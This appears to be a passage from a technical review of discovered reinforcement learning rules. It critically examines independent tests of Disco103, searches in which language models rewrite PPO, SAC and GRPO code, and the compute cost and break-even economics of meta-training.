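Disco103 and PPO were tuned unevenly. In most tests, Disco103 used a learning rate of 0.01, which suits Catch, while PPO used common default settings. On the larger grid, Luo tried four learning rates for PPO and found the default best, but did not tune the clip width or other settings. Lowering Disco103's learning rate to 0.0003 on that grid raised its final score from 0.974 to 0.995, although it took almost four times as long to approach its final level. Gaspard's agents might have gained from the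 same change, since their runs were more than three times as long.

In MinAtar Breakout, Disco103 averaged 12.3 points per game after 464,000 steps and PPO averaged 5.8, but the two collected almost the same number of points per step. Dividing points per game by points per step suggests that a game lasted about 140 steps under Disco103 and 70 under PPO. Disco103's agents apparently kept the ball in play for twice as long, while PPO's agents scored at the same pace over more, shorter games. Points per game seems the better measure of skill here, so Disco103's advantage is probably real after this many steps. In MinAtar Freeway, however, PPO collected significantly more reward than Disco103 in a separate comparison with eight runs per method.

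That comparison also included the learned optimizer OPEN, which has rarely been tested by anyone outside its team. At the normal reward size, PPO with OPEN and PPO with Adam were statistically indistinguishable in both games. When Luo multiplied the rewards by 100, OPEN did slightly worse than Adam in both.

Small details of the code could change the results considerably. Disco103 needs a value estimate from the hand-designed Retrace formula, and Luo tested both a correct version of the formula and one that shifted the weights on later rewards by one step. On the larger grid, Disco103 trailed A2C by 0.02 with the correct version and by 0.39 with the other. Luo used the correct version for most of the main tests. Someone who ports Disco103 to a new codebase could make the same error and conclude that the rule doesn't work.

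In one experiment, Luo switched off training of the rule's free predictions, y and z, and of the agent's prediction of its own next policy. The final score in Catch barely changed on an 8 × 8 grid but fell from 0.990 to 0.221 on a 16 × 16 grid. The predictions thus seem to be essential once a task is moderately difficult, as the DeepMind team's ablations on Atari had suggested.

### Rewards of different sizes

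Multiplying every reward in a game by 1,000 doesn't change which policy is best, but it changes the numbers an algorithm has to process, so practitioners often rescale or clip rewards by hand. Luo tested whether Disco103 works without this adjustment by multiplying the rewards in Catch by factors from 0.001 to 1,000.

The test concentrated on the rule's slower recurrent network. In one version it kept its memory throughout training, as usual. In the other, Luo reset that memory to zero after every update:

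| Rewards multiplied by | Score with normal memory | Score with memory reset |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Luo counts a score of at least 0.8 as success. By that standard, the normal rule works over a millionfold range of reward sizes, and the version without memory works over a thousandfold range. All of the difference is at the small end, where the rule needs its memory to treat tiny rewards as significant. The millionfold figure is slightly optimistic, because the score at a reward size of 0.001 only just met the threshold and was 0.68 in a second set of runs under the same conditions. A hundred-thousandfold range is a safer estimate and is still much wider than the range without memory.

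Luo took the memory from a donor agent, placed it in a new agent whose rewards were multiplied by 0.001, and held it fixed. The new agent scored 0.93 when the donor had trained with equally small rewards, but only 0.02 when the donor's rewards had been a million times larger. When Luo let the memory from the second donor change during training, the score rose to 0.53. The memory therefore seems to include something like a record of how large the rewards are, which the rule can slowly correct.

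Nobody wrote this useful ability to handle different reward sizes into the rule by hand. A2C failed at both extremes in the same task. Adding PopArt, a hand-designed method that normalises value estimates, fixed the problem for large rewards but not for small ones. The advantage didn't carry over to every task. In MinAtar Breakout, Disco103 handled all the reward sizes tested with or without its memory. In Freeway, its score with rewards a hundredth of the normal size fell to about 17% of its usual level, and PPO did better. PPO users may have less need for this ability because many PPO programs normalise advantages within each batch, which removes most of the effect of reward size on the policy update.

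### Adapting to a sudden change

A rule that carries information about the agent's whole history might adapt well when a task changes, or the old information might hinder it. To test this, Luo trained agents on Catch for 87,000 steps, swapped the effects of the left and right actions, trained them for another 87,000 steps, and measured their average score after the swap.

Disco103 averaged 0.563 and DQN 0.049, and the average difference between matched runs was 0.516. Some of that gap may come from the size of the store of past experience each method learned from, rather than from the discovered rule. DQN's store could hold 100,000 steps in this test, so it still contained all 87,000 earlier steps when the actions were swapped, and DQN went on learning from them. About 13,000 were left at the end of the run. Disco103's store held 28,672 steps, so it would have replaced all its old experience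 about a third of the way through the second half.

When Luo gave DQN a store of the same size, DQN's average rose to 0.656, and Disco103 went from leading by 0.516 to trailing by 0.090. Emptying DQN's store at the swap widened the gap to 0.315. Emptying the store is artificial, since an agent doesn't usually know when its task has changed, but matching the store sizes is an ordinary control. Disco103 had seemed to adapt faster mainly because it discarded its old experience sooner.

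The slow network's memory was not responsible for the adaptation either. When Luo froze it before the swap, Disco103's average was 0.553, almost unchanged. In another version of the test, where the reward moved but the actions stayed the same, Disco103 kept a small lead of 0.070 over DQN with a store of equal size. The results therefore don't show that either method is generally better.

PPO has no such store, since it discards each batch after training on it. When Luo swapped the actions in MinAtar Breakout, PPO returned to its earlier level of about 5 points per game by the end of the run. Disco103 fell from 9.8 to 8.8 but finished well ahead.

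### Exploration

DeepSea, the task that rewards an agent only if it moves right at every step, gets harder as the number of steps (its depth) grows. Luo counted how many of 15 agents learned to solve it reliably at each depth. Disco103 solved it in most runs up to depth 12, while PPO did so only up to depth 8. At depth 12, 12 Disco103 agents succeeded, compared with 2 PPO agents. A2C and DQN each had 11 successes at that depth, so the result shows a weakness of PPO at these settings more than a strength of Disco103.

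A further set of runs recorded whether agents ever found the reward, even once, in about 12,000 attempts:

| Depth | Disco103 | A2C | DQN | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 100 of 100 |
| 14 | 6 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 75 of 100 |
| 16 | 0 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 32 of 100 |

Disco103's agents found the reward less often than agents that learned nothing, probably because every move to the right carries a small penalty. An agent that learns quickly from the penalties will start to avoid the only path to the reward, while random play still sometimes reaches it. The short 20-update window in Disco103's meta-training may have made this worse. When Luo added a bonus for randomness, as PPO programs often do, Disco103 solved the task reliably only up to a depth of 10.

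### The missing test at full scale

Luo also tried Disco103 on the full Atari version of Pong, one of the games from its meta-training. All 30 runs stayed close to the worst possible score, and none improved by even two points. After a million steps, the first layer of the agent's network produced only zeros on a set of test images, so the agent effectively could not see the game. An overly high learning rate or other faults in the setup can cause this, and Luo did not establish the cause. The runs were also short by Atari standards.

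Nobody outside Google DeepMind seems to have published a successful run of Disco103 at the scale of the *Nature* tests, which used large image-based networks and hundreds of millions of steps. The record scores on Atari and ProcGen therefore come only from the team's own experiments. Another team could run such a test without repeating the compute-intensive meta-training, because the weights are public. One direct test would be to train PPO and Disco103 on Crafter, which was not used in the meta-training, with the same network, the same amount of experience and an equal search over learning rates.

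## Language models that rewrite reinforcement learning code

Disco103 stores its update rule in about 750,000 network weights, which nobody can read or edit by hand. A search can instead use a language model to propose changes to a training program's source code. Older program searches mostly changed code at random, and the one that found the Lion optimizer evaluated 30,000 functions in a single run. Language models have been trained on text about PPO and related algorithms, so their proposals are more likely to work than random changes. Searches that use language models usually evaluate tens of algorithms instead of thousands, according to the 2025 comparison of search methods by Goldie and colleagues.

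### The basic loop

*Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple version of the loop. The project used AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, to improve algorithms for games with several players:

1. The population of programs starts with a standard implementation of a known algorithm.
2. AlphaEvolve samples a parent program, favouring those with high scores.
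3. A language model receives the parent's code and rewrites it to improve the score.
4. AlphaEvolve runs the new program on a few small games and scores the result.
5. If the program is valid, it joins the population, and the loop returns to step 2.

In reinforcement learning, step 4 is slow because scoring a program means training an agent, and unreliable because luck has a large effect on the result. In RLDISCOVER, Li and colleagues used one evolved program in three training runs on a robot-arm pick-and-place task, and the returns were 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9. If a search scores each program on a single run, it will keep some that were only lucky, but repeating every run means it can test only a few programs.

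### RLDISCOVER's components and levels of testing

Li and colleagues divided a working training program into five Python functions that a language model can rewrite:

| Component | What it does | Standard version in PPO |
|---|---|---|
| State encoding | Prepares observations for the agent's networks | A plain network |
| Value target | Calculates what the critic should predict | A mix of rewards and the critic's later predictions |
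| Critic loss | Measures the critic's error | Squared error |
| Policy objective | Turns advantages into a signal for the policy | The clipped objective |
| Exploration bonus | Adjusts the reward to encourage exploration | A bonus for randomness |

Rewriting all five at once usually breaks the program, while rewriting them separately misses changes that only work together. The search therefore has two phases. In the first, the language model edits one component at a time, in batches of ten proposals. The next component to edit is the one with the highest value of

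g + c·√(ln t / n)

where g is the average gain from editing that component so far, n is the number of batches spent on it and t is the total number of batches. The second term favours components that have had little attention, and c shrinks over time. The search stops editing a component once several batches in a row have gained less than 2%. It then combines the best versions, starting with the one that gained most, and keeps each only if the score doesn't fall.

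In the second phase, the language model can edit any combination of components. After each round, the system adds short notes to the prompt about what distinguished the best programs.

Three levels of testing narrow the candidates:

| Training steps | Runs per program | Programs tested |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1 | About 230 |
| 200,000 | 2 | About 18 |
| 1 million | 3 | 5 |

The team estimates that this takes about a fifteenth of the compute needed to test every candidate in full. However, the first level can discard programs that start slowly but finish well, much as meta-gradients miss benefits that appear late in training. Rankings at the second level agreed well with the final ones (a correlation of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the evidence for the first level is weaker. A time limit also cut short 40% to 65% of PPO's runs at the first level. A simpler search that trained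 every candidate in full found better programs on both PPO tasks used to compare the two methods.

### Results against the team's own baselines

RLDISCOVER raised the average return on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm. The median gain was 39.8% on 17 SAC tasks, 83.6% on five PPO tasks and 32.1% on four DQN tasks. The team measured these gains against its own implementations and reused SAC's settings for PPO without adjusting them.

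The next table compares the evolved PPO programs with an unevolved SAC from CleanRL, an open-source library of single-file implementations. Every agent trained for a million steps:

| Task | PPO | Evolved PPO | CleanRL's SAC, unevolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,920 | **3,526** | 2,361 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,724 | 4,234 | **11,002** |
| Ant | 776 | 2,789 | **4,075** |
| Walker2d | 4,023 | 4,440 | **4,672** |
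| Humanoid | 607 | 809 | **5,166** |

Unevolved SAC did better than evolved PPO on four of the five tasks, although the difference on Walker2d was small. PPO runs take less compute, since the same budget covered 13 full evaluations for SAC and 43 for PPO. But someone who wanted the highest return from a million steps would usually gain more by switching to SAC than by evolving PPO.

Results also vary from one search to the next. For an ablation study, Li and colleagues repeated the PPO search three times on two of the tasks. The winning programs averaged about 3,400 on Hopper, close to the figure in the table, but only about 3,000 on HalfCheetah, well below 4,234.

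The largest SAC gains are hard to interpret. On a task where a robot arm pushes an object, the average return rose 363-fold, from 5 to 1,825, but the returns of the three runs were 240, 4,459 and 776. In the programs for robot arms and simulated driving, most of the new code is in the state encoder, which converts raw observations into task-specific geometric features. Some locomotion programs also multiply the reward by five or ten. These changes can be useful, but they don't make SAC a better general algorithm.

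### The same search from stronger code

To check how much the gains depended on a weak start, Li and colleagues ran the SAC search again on nine locomotion tasks, beginning with open-source programs. They kept the network size and settings the same:

| Task | Team's code | Evolved from it | Open-source code | Evolved from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah-run | 302 | 647 | 713 | 856 |
| Walker-walk | 680 | 971 | 968 | 973 |
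| Walker-run | 488 | 586 | 753 | 773 |
| Quadruped-walk | 932 | 940 | 925 | 941 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,094 | 9,054 | 11,002 | 11,065 |
| Hopper | 2,475 | 2,781 | 2,361 | 2,833 |
| Walker2d | 3,883 | 5,429 | 4,672 | 4,690 |
| Ant | 3,733 | 3,786 | 4,075 | 5,189 |
| Humanoid | 4,999 | 5,281 | 5,166 | 5,644 |

The median gain fell from 20.1% to 2.6% when the search started from the stronger program. Before any search, CleanRL's program scored more than twice as high as the team's on HalfCheetah, so implementation details had a larger effect there than evolution. On four of the nine tasks, including HalfCheetah, a user of the team's code would have done better by downloading CleanRL's open-source version than by running the search.

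All nine open-source programs improved. If each were equally likely to rise or fall, all nine would rise only once in 512 times, so some of the improvement is probably real. But the reported scores come from the same three random seeds as the final selection, which weakens this evidence. Six of the nine gains are also smaller than the combined spread between runs, and of the other three, only Ant's 27% gain is large.

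PPO was not tested a second time with open-source code as the starting program. If its gains depended on the starting program as much as SAC's did, most of the 83.6% gain would disappear. SAC's results can't show whether they did, because the two algorithms have different weaknesses.

### What the evolved programs changed

The separate searches often arrived at the same ideas. The most common was a critic loss that limits the effect of large errors, which appeared in the best programs for 16 of 17 SAC tasks, all five PPO tasks and three of four DQN tasks. With squared error, a prediction that is wrong by 20 pulls on the network 20 times as hard as one that is wrong by 1. One evolved program uses a version of the Huber loss instead. For an error e, it charges

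e² / (2δ) if |e| is below δ

|e| − δ/2 otherwise

The slope never exceeds 1, however large the error. The program keeps δ near the 90th percentile of recent errors, so the limit applies to roughly the largest tenth of them. It also weights overestimates in the loss between 1.2 and 3 times as heavily as underestimates, depending on how much SAC's two critics disagree.

In 11 of the 17 SAC programs, the encoder compresses large observations logarithmically, so that 100 becomes about 4.6. Twelve of the 17 change how SAC combines its two critics, often gradually during training. All five PPO programs change the limit on each policy update and how the advantage estimate balances rewards against the critic's predictions.

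Most of the components are familiar. DQN used a Huber loss in 2015, and DreamerV3 used the logarithmic compression in 2023. Some combinations and schedules seem to be new.

### Evolving GRPO for language models

Searching for a better way to train language models takes more compute, because each evaluation requires training a language model. In *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) limited the compute by using a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and 5,000 mathematics problems. Their system, POISE, starts from GRPO and uses Gemini 3 Pro to propose and implement changes. Gemini also writes a diagnosis of each result, which it uses in later proposals.

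For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of answers, eight in this case, and gives each one the advantage

A = (r − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one of the eight answers is right, with a reward of 1, and the others get 0, the right answer's advantage is about 2.6 and the others' is about −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

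The best of the 63 variants, VM-AV-GRPO, calculates μ and σ only from answers in the correct format and gives the rest a fixed penalty. It also includes some imaginary right and wrong answers in the calculation. If one of each were added to a group of eight wrong answers, μ would be 0.1 and σ would be 0.3, so each of the eight would get an advantage of −0.33 instead of zero. The variant also weakens the penalty for wrong answers that are longer than average.

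The weighted average across six benchmarks rose from 47.8 with GRPO to 52.5 with VM-AV-GRPO. The largest gain was on AIME 2025, a competition with 30 problems, where the number solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 8 (26.7%) to 13 (43.3%). These five additional problems and one more from AIME 2024 account for about 4.0 of the 4.6 points gained.

The small number of problems matters because the same weighted average guided the search. Of the 63 variants, 24 scored above GRPO, one tied and 38 scored below it. The best of so many noisy scores will usually overstate an algorithm's quality, and Xia and colleagues report only one score per variant, without measuring how much it varies between training runs. Testing on new problems and repeating the training a few times would make the result much more convincing.

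The winner, VM-AV-GRPO, descended from a variant that scored just 44.2, so a search that kept only improvements on GRPO would have missed it.

*ASI-Evolve* (2026) reports a similar search with a larger model, Qwen-3-14B-base. The system started from ten papers on improving GRPO. Its best variants raised scores from 67.5 to 80.0 on AMC competition problems, from 20.0 to 31.7 on AIME 2024 and from 45.9 to 51.0 on OlympiadBench. As with POISE, the reported comparison is with plain GRPO. The hand-designed improvements in those ten papers would have been a more demanding baseline.

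Changing GRPO's settings may achieve as much as changing its code. The language model agent in *LLMZero* (2026) adjusts several settings at each checkpoint, including the learning rate, answer length and sampling temperature. On four tasks, it beat a grid search over settings by 6% to 15%. POISE beat GRPO by about 10%, but its GRPO baseline kept the same settings throughout. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but a better-tuned GRPO might have closed much of the gap.

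### Forbidding the standard methods

RLDISCOVER and POISE both start from a known algorithm and stay fairly close to it. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) tried to force something new by prohibiting critics, temporal-difference learning and any target based on the agent's own value estimates, which rules out PPO, SAC and DQN.

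GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus each wrote and recombined programs for ten generations, in two separate searches. Every program trained five agents on each of five tasks. GPT-5.2's best programs scored 0.65 to 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 for Claude's, so only GPT-5.2's programs went on to the final tests.

In the first of the two finalists, CG-FPD, the agent learns a model of its environment, plans a few steps ahead with it and trains its policy to imitate the plans. The second, DF-CWP-CP, improves the policy by differentiating through the learned model. The table gives average peak returns, and higher is better even when the numbers are negative:

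| Task | PPO | SAC | CG-FPD | DF-CWP-CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 247 | – | 241 | **261** |
| MountainCar | −128 | – | **−106** | −109 |
| Acrobot | **−64** | – | −91 | −79 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,579 | **4,989** | 2,408 | 2,104 |
| Reacher | −3.2 | **−2.1** | −2.7 | −5.4 |
| Swimmer | 95 | 88 | **248** | 220 |
| Walker2d | 3,163 | **4,595** | 1,604 | 1,298 |
| Pusher | **−25.5** | **−25.5** | −27.2 | −39.9 |

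Each finalist beat PPO on four tasks, lost on four and tied on two easy balancing tasks, where all three got perfect scores. SAC did better than both finalists on every continuous task in the table except Swimmer.

The comparison favours the new rules in at least two ways. It uses peak scores, which helps the new rules more because their agents often reached a high score and then lost it before training ended. Sygkounas and colleagues also tuned the finalists after the search and mention no equivalent step for PPO. The policy networks were the same size, but the new rules also train a model of the environment, so the new rules and PPO can need different amounts of computation for the same amount of experience.

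The experiment still shows that a language model can write a complete, working algorithm without the usual components. Sygkounas and colleagues describe the finalists as new combinations of existing mechanisms, not fundamentally new kinds of update. Their PPO score on HalfCheetah is close to the 1,724 that Li and colleagues report in RLDISCOVER, so that baseline doesn't look unusually weak for common settings.

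### When language models make good proposals

The 2025 study by Goldie and colleagues helps explain why these searches tend to stay near known algorithms. Its results for LPO and OPEN, described earlier, fit a pattern across the design problems on which it compared search methods:

| What the search had to design | How the language model's proposals did |
|---|---|
| LPO's drift function | Worst on the training tasks, best on unfamiliar ones |
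| A simple optimizer using gradients and their averages | Best on both |
| OPEN without memory | Failed |
| OPEN with memory | Beat the evolved network on unfamiliar tasks, but stayed close to Adam |
| LPG's whole update rule | Not tested, because there was no known algorithm to start from |

The proposals worked when the inputs were easy to understand and a good algorithm already existed. The model used OPEN's many unusual inputs poorly even though the prompt explained them, and many of the resulting programs produced errors. The simple optimizer and the program based on Adam also benefited from learning rates tuned on each environment.

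Goldie and colleagues also tested distillation, in which a second network learns to imitate an evolved one. The second network can learn from artificial inputs, so no further agent training is needed. A copy of the same size sometimes did better on unfamiliar tasks, probably because imitation smooths out the original's quirks. Halving the width of each layer was riskier. Distillation worked poorly for OPEN with memory, which has to run over thousands of steps. Each search ran only once, so small differences between methods are uncertain.

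They recommend language models for problems with few inputs and a good starting point, and evolved networks for problems with many inputs. A language model is well suited to rewriting PPO's drift function, but probably not a rule as large as DiscoRL's, which includes predictions with no predefined meaning.

*Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a more general test of such agents. Its task generator, DiscoGen, chooses a field, the parts of a program that an agent can edit, and the datasets or environments on which the agent can experiment. It then scores the agent's algorithm on datasets or environments that the agent has never seen. In one reinforcement learning task, the agent might design PPO's loss using Ant and the game Freeway, and DiscoGen would test that loss on a robot-arm task and Craftax.

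The researchers tested three open models on a fixed selection of these tasks called DiscoBench. The strongest, DeepSeek-V3.2, produced a working algorithm in 71% of attempts when it had to write one part of the program, and in 41% when it had to write every part. A test of all 63 combinations of six parts of a reinforcement learning program showed the same decline.

Code that ran often did not improve on the standard implementation. Goldie and colleagues compared them using Elo ratings, as in chess, and the standard implementation ranked above all three models. Its lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 implies it would win about 64% of comparisons on the datasets the agent had used and 70% on the hidden ones. The wider gap on the latter suggests some overfitting. All three models date from 2025 and are far behind the best of late 2026, so these success rates are probably out of date.

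Most of these tests gave the agent empty functions to fill in. When DeepSeek-V3.2 started with working code instead, its success rate rose from 75% to 92% on a smaller set of tasks, but the algorithms it wrote often stayed close to the original. RLDISCOVER and POISE also start from working code, which improves reliability but narrows the search.

### Readable code compared with neural rules

Readable code lets outsiders check an explanation as well as a score. Xia and colleagues credit part of their gain to "analytic-variance scaling", which they introduced in an ancestor of VM-AV-GRPO that scored 50.9. It calculates σ as

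√( average of r² − μ² )

This is just another way to calculate a standard deviation. It matches the formula Xia and colleagues give for GRPO, except in how it avoids division by zero. The variant's parent had measured σ over the whole batch, and this step went back to measuring it over the group. The gain over GRPO must therefore come mostly from other changes, such as a stricter format penalty and a smaller bonus for randomness, or from chance. Nobody could find a similar redundancy in Disco103 by reading its weights.

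Reading the code can also explain a failed search. Starting from the team's own code, RLDISCOVER gained only 1.4% on Ant. Li and colleagues found that three of the five components were unchanged and concluded that the search had explored too little. However, all 17 evolved SAC programs contain an unused branch for PPO-style training. The team relied on the code rather than the language model's description of its changes.

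A readable program can still transfer poorly. Li and colleagues tested four evolved SAC programs, each on eight tasks that had not been used in its search. Three programs beat the team's SAC baseline on six or seven of the eight tasks, while the fourth beat it on only two. The fourth may have failed because its code contained fixed step counts that suited one task, whereas the successful programs scheduled changes by the fraction of training completed.

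The program evolved on Humanoid had the best average transfer and beat the team's own SAC on seven of the eight tasks. But its scores, converted back to raw returns, would have beaten the unevolved open-source programs on only three: Hopper, Walker2d and Ant.

To adopt Disco103, a user has to build an agent that makes its unusual set of predictions and run a large network during training. An evolved critic loss fits into an existing PPO program in a few lines, and the user can change or remove it. But Disco103 is a single rule for many tasks, while RLDISCOVER ran a separate search for each of its 26 combinations. A user with a new task would have to run another search or hope that an old program transfers. Li and colleagues plan to release their code and programs only once a venue accepts the paper. For now, replacing PPO's squared critic error with a Huber loss is the easiest change to adopt.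 It is the idea their searches found most often, and anyone can test it without running a search.

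## What meta-training costs and when it pays

A search is worthwhile if it uses less compute than it saves in later training, whether it is run separately for every task or once, at very large scale, to find a general rule.

The table gives each search's compute as its team reported it, the same figure in hours, and the number of environment steps. Most step counts come from multiplying published settings. For example, LPO's is 672 generations × 32 training runs × 30 million steps.

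| Search | Reported compute | In hours | Environment steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPO | 4 V100 GPUs for 2 days | 192 GPU-hours | 645 billion |
| LPO-Zero | 350 TPUv4i chips for 2 days | 16,800 chip-hours | about 8 trillion |
| OPEN, one task | 16 to 32 GPU-days | 384 to 768 GPU-hours | 224 billion to 1.1 trillion |
| OPEN, four games | about 60 GPU-days | 1,440 GPU-hours | 768 billion |
| OPEN, gridworlds | 7 GPU-days | 168 GPU-hours | 672 billion |
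| VeLO | about 4,000 TPU-months | 2.9 million TPU-hours | none |
| Disco57 | 1,024 TPUv3 cores for 64 hours | 65,536 core-hours | 34 billion, up to the best rule |
| Disco103 | 2,048 TPUv3 cores for 60 hours | 122,880 core-hours | – |
| GREMLIN | 8 shared A5000 GPUs | 616 GPU-hours | 0.22 billion |
| RLDISCOVER, one search | 87 GPU-hours | 87 GPU-hours | 0.03 billion |

The hours can't be added because they measure different things. A TPUv3 core is half a chip, while a TPUv4i is a whole chip of a later design. Goldie and colleagues trained OPEN on five GPU models, some much older than others. GREMLIN's 616 hours include time the GPUs spent synchronising and transferring files, and Gaspard warns against comparing them with DiscoRL's core-hours. RLDISCOVER's 87 hours cover testing the candidate programs but not the language model that wrote them.

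The differences are still large enough to be informative. In their 2025 comparison of search methods, Goldie and colleagues warn that meta-learning experiments can take thousands of TPU-months, but that figure is for VeLO and is far above any other in the table. LPO's search took about a weekend on a single machine.

LPO-Zero shows how much a good starting point can save. Its search made about 400 updates, each from 350 gradient estimates that took two full PPO runs apiece. That is 280,000 training runs, 13 times as many as LPO's search, and the result was still far worse than LPO, which had PPO's drift function built in. (The 8 trillion steps in the table assume that these runs were as long as LPO's.)

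### Experience and the speed of the simulator

LPO's search used about 19 times as much experience as Disco57's search needed to reach its best rule, but far less hardware. This is mainly because Lu and colleagues ran everything in parallel in Brax, simulating 2,048 copies of the robot at once for each agent. Each 30-million-step run took about 32 seconds on one GPU. Atari emulators normally run on CPUs, and DiscoRL's agents had to process every screen image with a large network.

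RLDISCOVER is a closer comparison because its locomotion tasks resemble Brax's. An entire search used about 34 million steps, slightly more than one of LPO's 21,504 training runs, but took 87 GPU-hours, nearly half as many as LPO's whole search. Part of the difference in GPU time per step comes from SAC, which updates its networks far more often per step than PPO does, and the rest comes from slower simulation and less parallel training.

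The search methods also get different amounts of information from a step. Evolution strategies reduce each of LPO's 30-million-step runs to one number, the agent's final return. This is enough to adjust a drift network with 1,152 weights, provided that experience takes almost no computation to generate. DiscoRL's meta-gradient gives a direction of improvement for all of the rule's roughly 750,000 weights after every 20 updates. It uses experience more sparingly but needs much more computation and memory per step.

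### How MixFlow-MG made meta-gradients cheaper

Computing a meta-gradient involves differentiating the agent's own gradient, which brings in the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the agent's loss. MixFlow-MG, a method from Kemaev and colleagues, reduces the computation and memory required by running one level of the meta-gradient calculation in forward mode.

As the program works backward through the updates, it keeps a vector v, which records how a change in each agent parameter would affect later performance. At each update it needs only the product vᵀH, not the whole table. All the open-source programs that Kemaev and colleagues checked used the standard method, which works backward at both levels.

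The method relies on the Hessian being symmetric, which means vᵀH contains the same numbers as Hv. Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes when the parameters move in the direction v.

Hv ≈ ( ∇L(θ + hv) − ∇L(θ) ) / h, for a very small h

Take the loss L = x²y at x = 1 and y = 1. Its gradient is (2xy, x²) = (2, 1). If x increases by 0.01, the gradient becomes (2.02, 1.0201), so the rate of change is about (2, 2), which is the first column of the Hessian and also its first row. Forward-mode differentiation calculates this rate exactly by tracking the change alongside the gradient calculation, so the program doesn't have to store the inner backward pass.

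Kemaev and colleagues tested MixFlow-MG on three kinds of meta-learning with language models, using 135 combinations of settings for each. In 80% of cases, it reduced the temporary memory needed for the calculation by about 75% or more, but the median reduction in time was only 12%. The comparison slightly favours MixFlow-MG because the researchers also made it save the inner gradients for reuse, an improvement the standard version lacked.

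The memory saving matters more than the 12% saving in time, which would hardly change the table, because memory had limited both the size of the agents and the number of updates in the window. Temporary memory grows with the number of layers in the agent's network under the standard method, but not under MixFlow-MG. The program still has to keep a copy of the agent's parameters for every update in the window, so long windows still need a lot of memory. The tests used only two to eight updates and did not include DiscoRL, whose window has 20. On the project page, Oh and colleagues list mixed-mode differentiation as one of several techniques that made their search feasible, along with lower-precision arithmetic and moving parameters out of the chip's memory ahead of time.

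### What the user pays

The discoverer runs the search only once. Anyone can then download Disco103 for free, under a licence that permits commercial use, but must run its meta-network at every update of every agent. This adds proportionally more computation for a small agent than for a large one, whose own network accounts for most of the total. DPO's two lines, by contrast, take about as long to compute as PPO's clipping.

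Learned optimizers fall in between. OPEN runs more slowly than Adam. Based on the running times Goldie and colleagues measured, it would save time only if it reached the same score in at least 39% fewer steps on Breakout or 26% fewer on Ant. VeLO would need at least 43% fewer steps on Ant.

Better code can reduce this overhead. In *PyLO*, Janson, Thérien and colleagues (2026) rewrote the GPU code of several learned optimizers for PyTorch. For a language model with 355 million parameters, they cut the time of one VeLO step from 2,379 milliseconds to 284, compared with 20 for Adam. They put the remaining slowdown at 5 to 10 times, but in their own single-GPU benchmarks, VeLO's step took 14 times as long as Adam's on the language model and 23 times as long on an image model.

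The optimizer's step is only part of each update, though, and the time it takes doesn't grow with the batch size. When Janson and colleagues trained a smaller language model on four GPUs and split the optimizer's work among them, a complete update took only 13% longer with VeLO than with Adam. PPO agents in simple games probably benefit less, because they have small networks and make many quick updates.

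### The break-even calculation

If a new rule reaches the same score as the old one with less compute, the search pays for itself after

number of training runs = cost of the search / saving per run

The saving is what remains after subtracting the user's overhead. If it is zero or negative, the search never breaks even, however small it was. The two examples below use real search costs and invented savings.

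**Small scale.** One RLDISCOVER search takes 87 GPU-hours. According to Li and colleagues, a full evaluation of a program, which trains three agents, takes about 5.8 GPU-hours, or 1.9 per agent. The search therefore uses as much compute as training 45 agents. If the evolved program halved the training time, it would save about 0.97 GPU-hours per run and break even after 90 runs. If it saved 10%, it would break even after 450. The runs would have to be on the same task or a very similar one. A laboratory that trains the same simulated robot hundreds of times might do that many runs, but someone who needs one working controller would not.

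The search that produced Disco103 took 122,880 core-hours. If a company's typical training run takes 10,000 core-hours and the rule saves 20% of that, the company would need 62 runs to save as much compute as the search used. With a saving of 2%, it would need 615. A company that downloads the rule skips the search and saves compute from the first run, though it still has to install and test the rule.

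A fast simulator reduces the compute needed for the search, but it also leaves less to save on each later run. On Ant, LPO's search used as much compute as 21,504 ordinary training runs. Even if LPO halved the compute needed for training, it would take about 43,000 further runs on Ant to recover what the search used. If it instead saved 10 GPU-hours on each run of some slower task, 20 runs would be enough. The case for searching in Brax therefore depends on transfer to tasks that need more compute, which makes DPO's poor performance in the informal MuJoCo trial a more serious problem than it might seem.

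Metz and colleagues reasoned similarly about VeLO. They thought meta-training for a single task took too much compute for most applications, so they meta-trained one optimizer for a huge range of tasks. This saves compute overall only if enough people use the optimizer. If each large training run saved 2,000 hours, VeLO would need about 1,500 such runs to make up for its meta-training, ignoring differences between types of TPU.

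The formula doesn't apply when a new rule reaches a score that the old one can't reach with any amount of training. Anyone choosing between them then has to decide how much the higher score matters, and whether tuning PPO for the same number of hours would have produced it.

### Did discovery take only three experiments per game?

The *Nature* paper on DiscoRL describes discovering a rule by meta-training as arguably more efficient than designing one by hand, which usually takes many more experiments as well as the researchers' time. Its best Disco57 rule appeared after about 600 million steps per Atari game, the equivalent of three standard 200-million-step experiments per game.

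This is a fair count of experience but a less informative measure of compute. Three experiments on each of 57 games make 171 standard runs, and 65,536 core-hours divided by 171 is about 383 core-hours per run. An ordinary run with the same agent should take less, because it doesn't have to differentiate through 20 updates at a time. The count also leaves out any search after the best rule appeared, which may account for some of those core-hours. A team can only tell which rule was best by continuing the search. When Goldie and colleagues trained OPEN on Ant, they ran about 700 generations and used the optimizer from generation 168, so roughly three-quarters of the search came after the version they kept.

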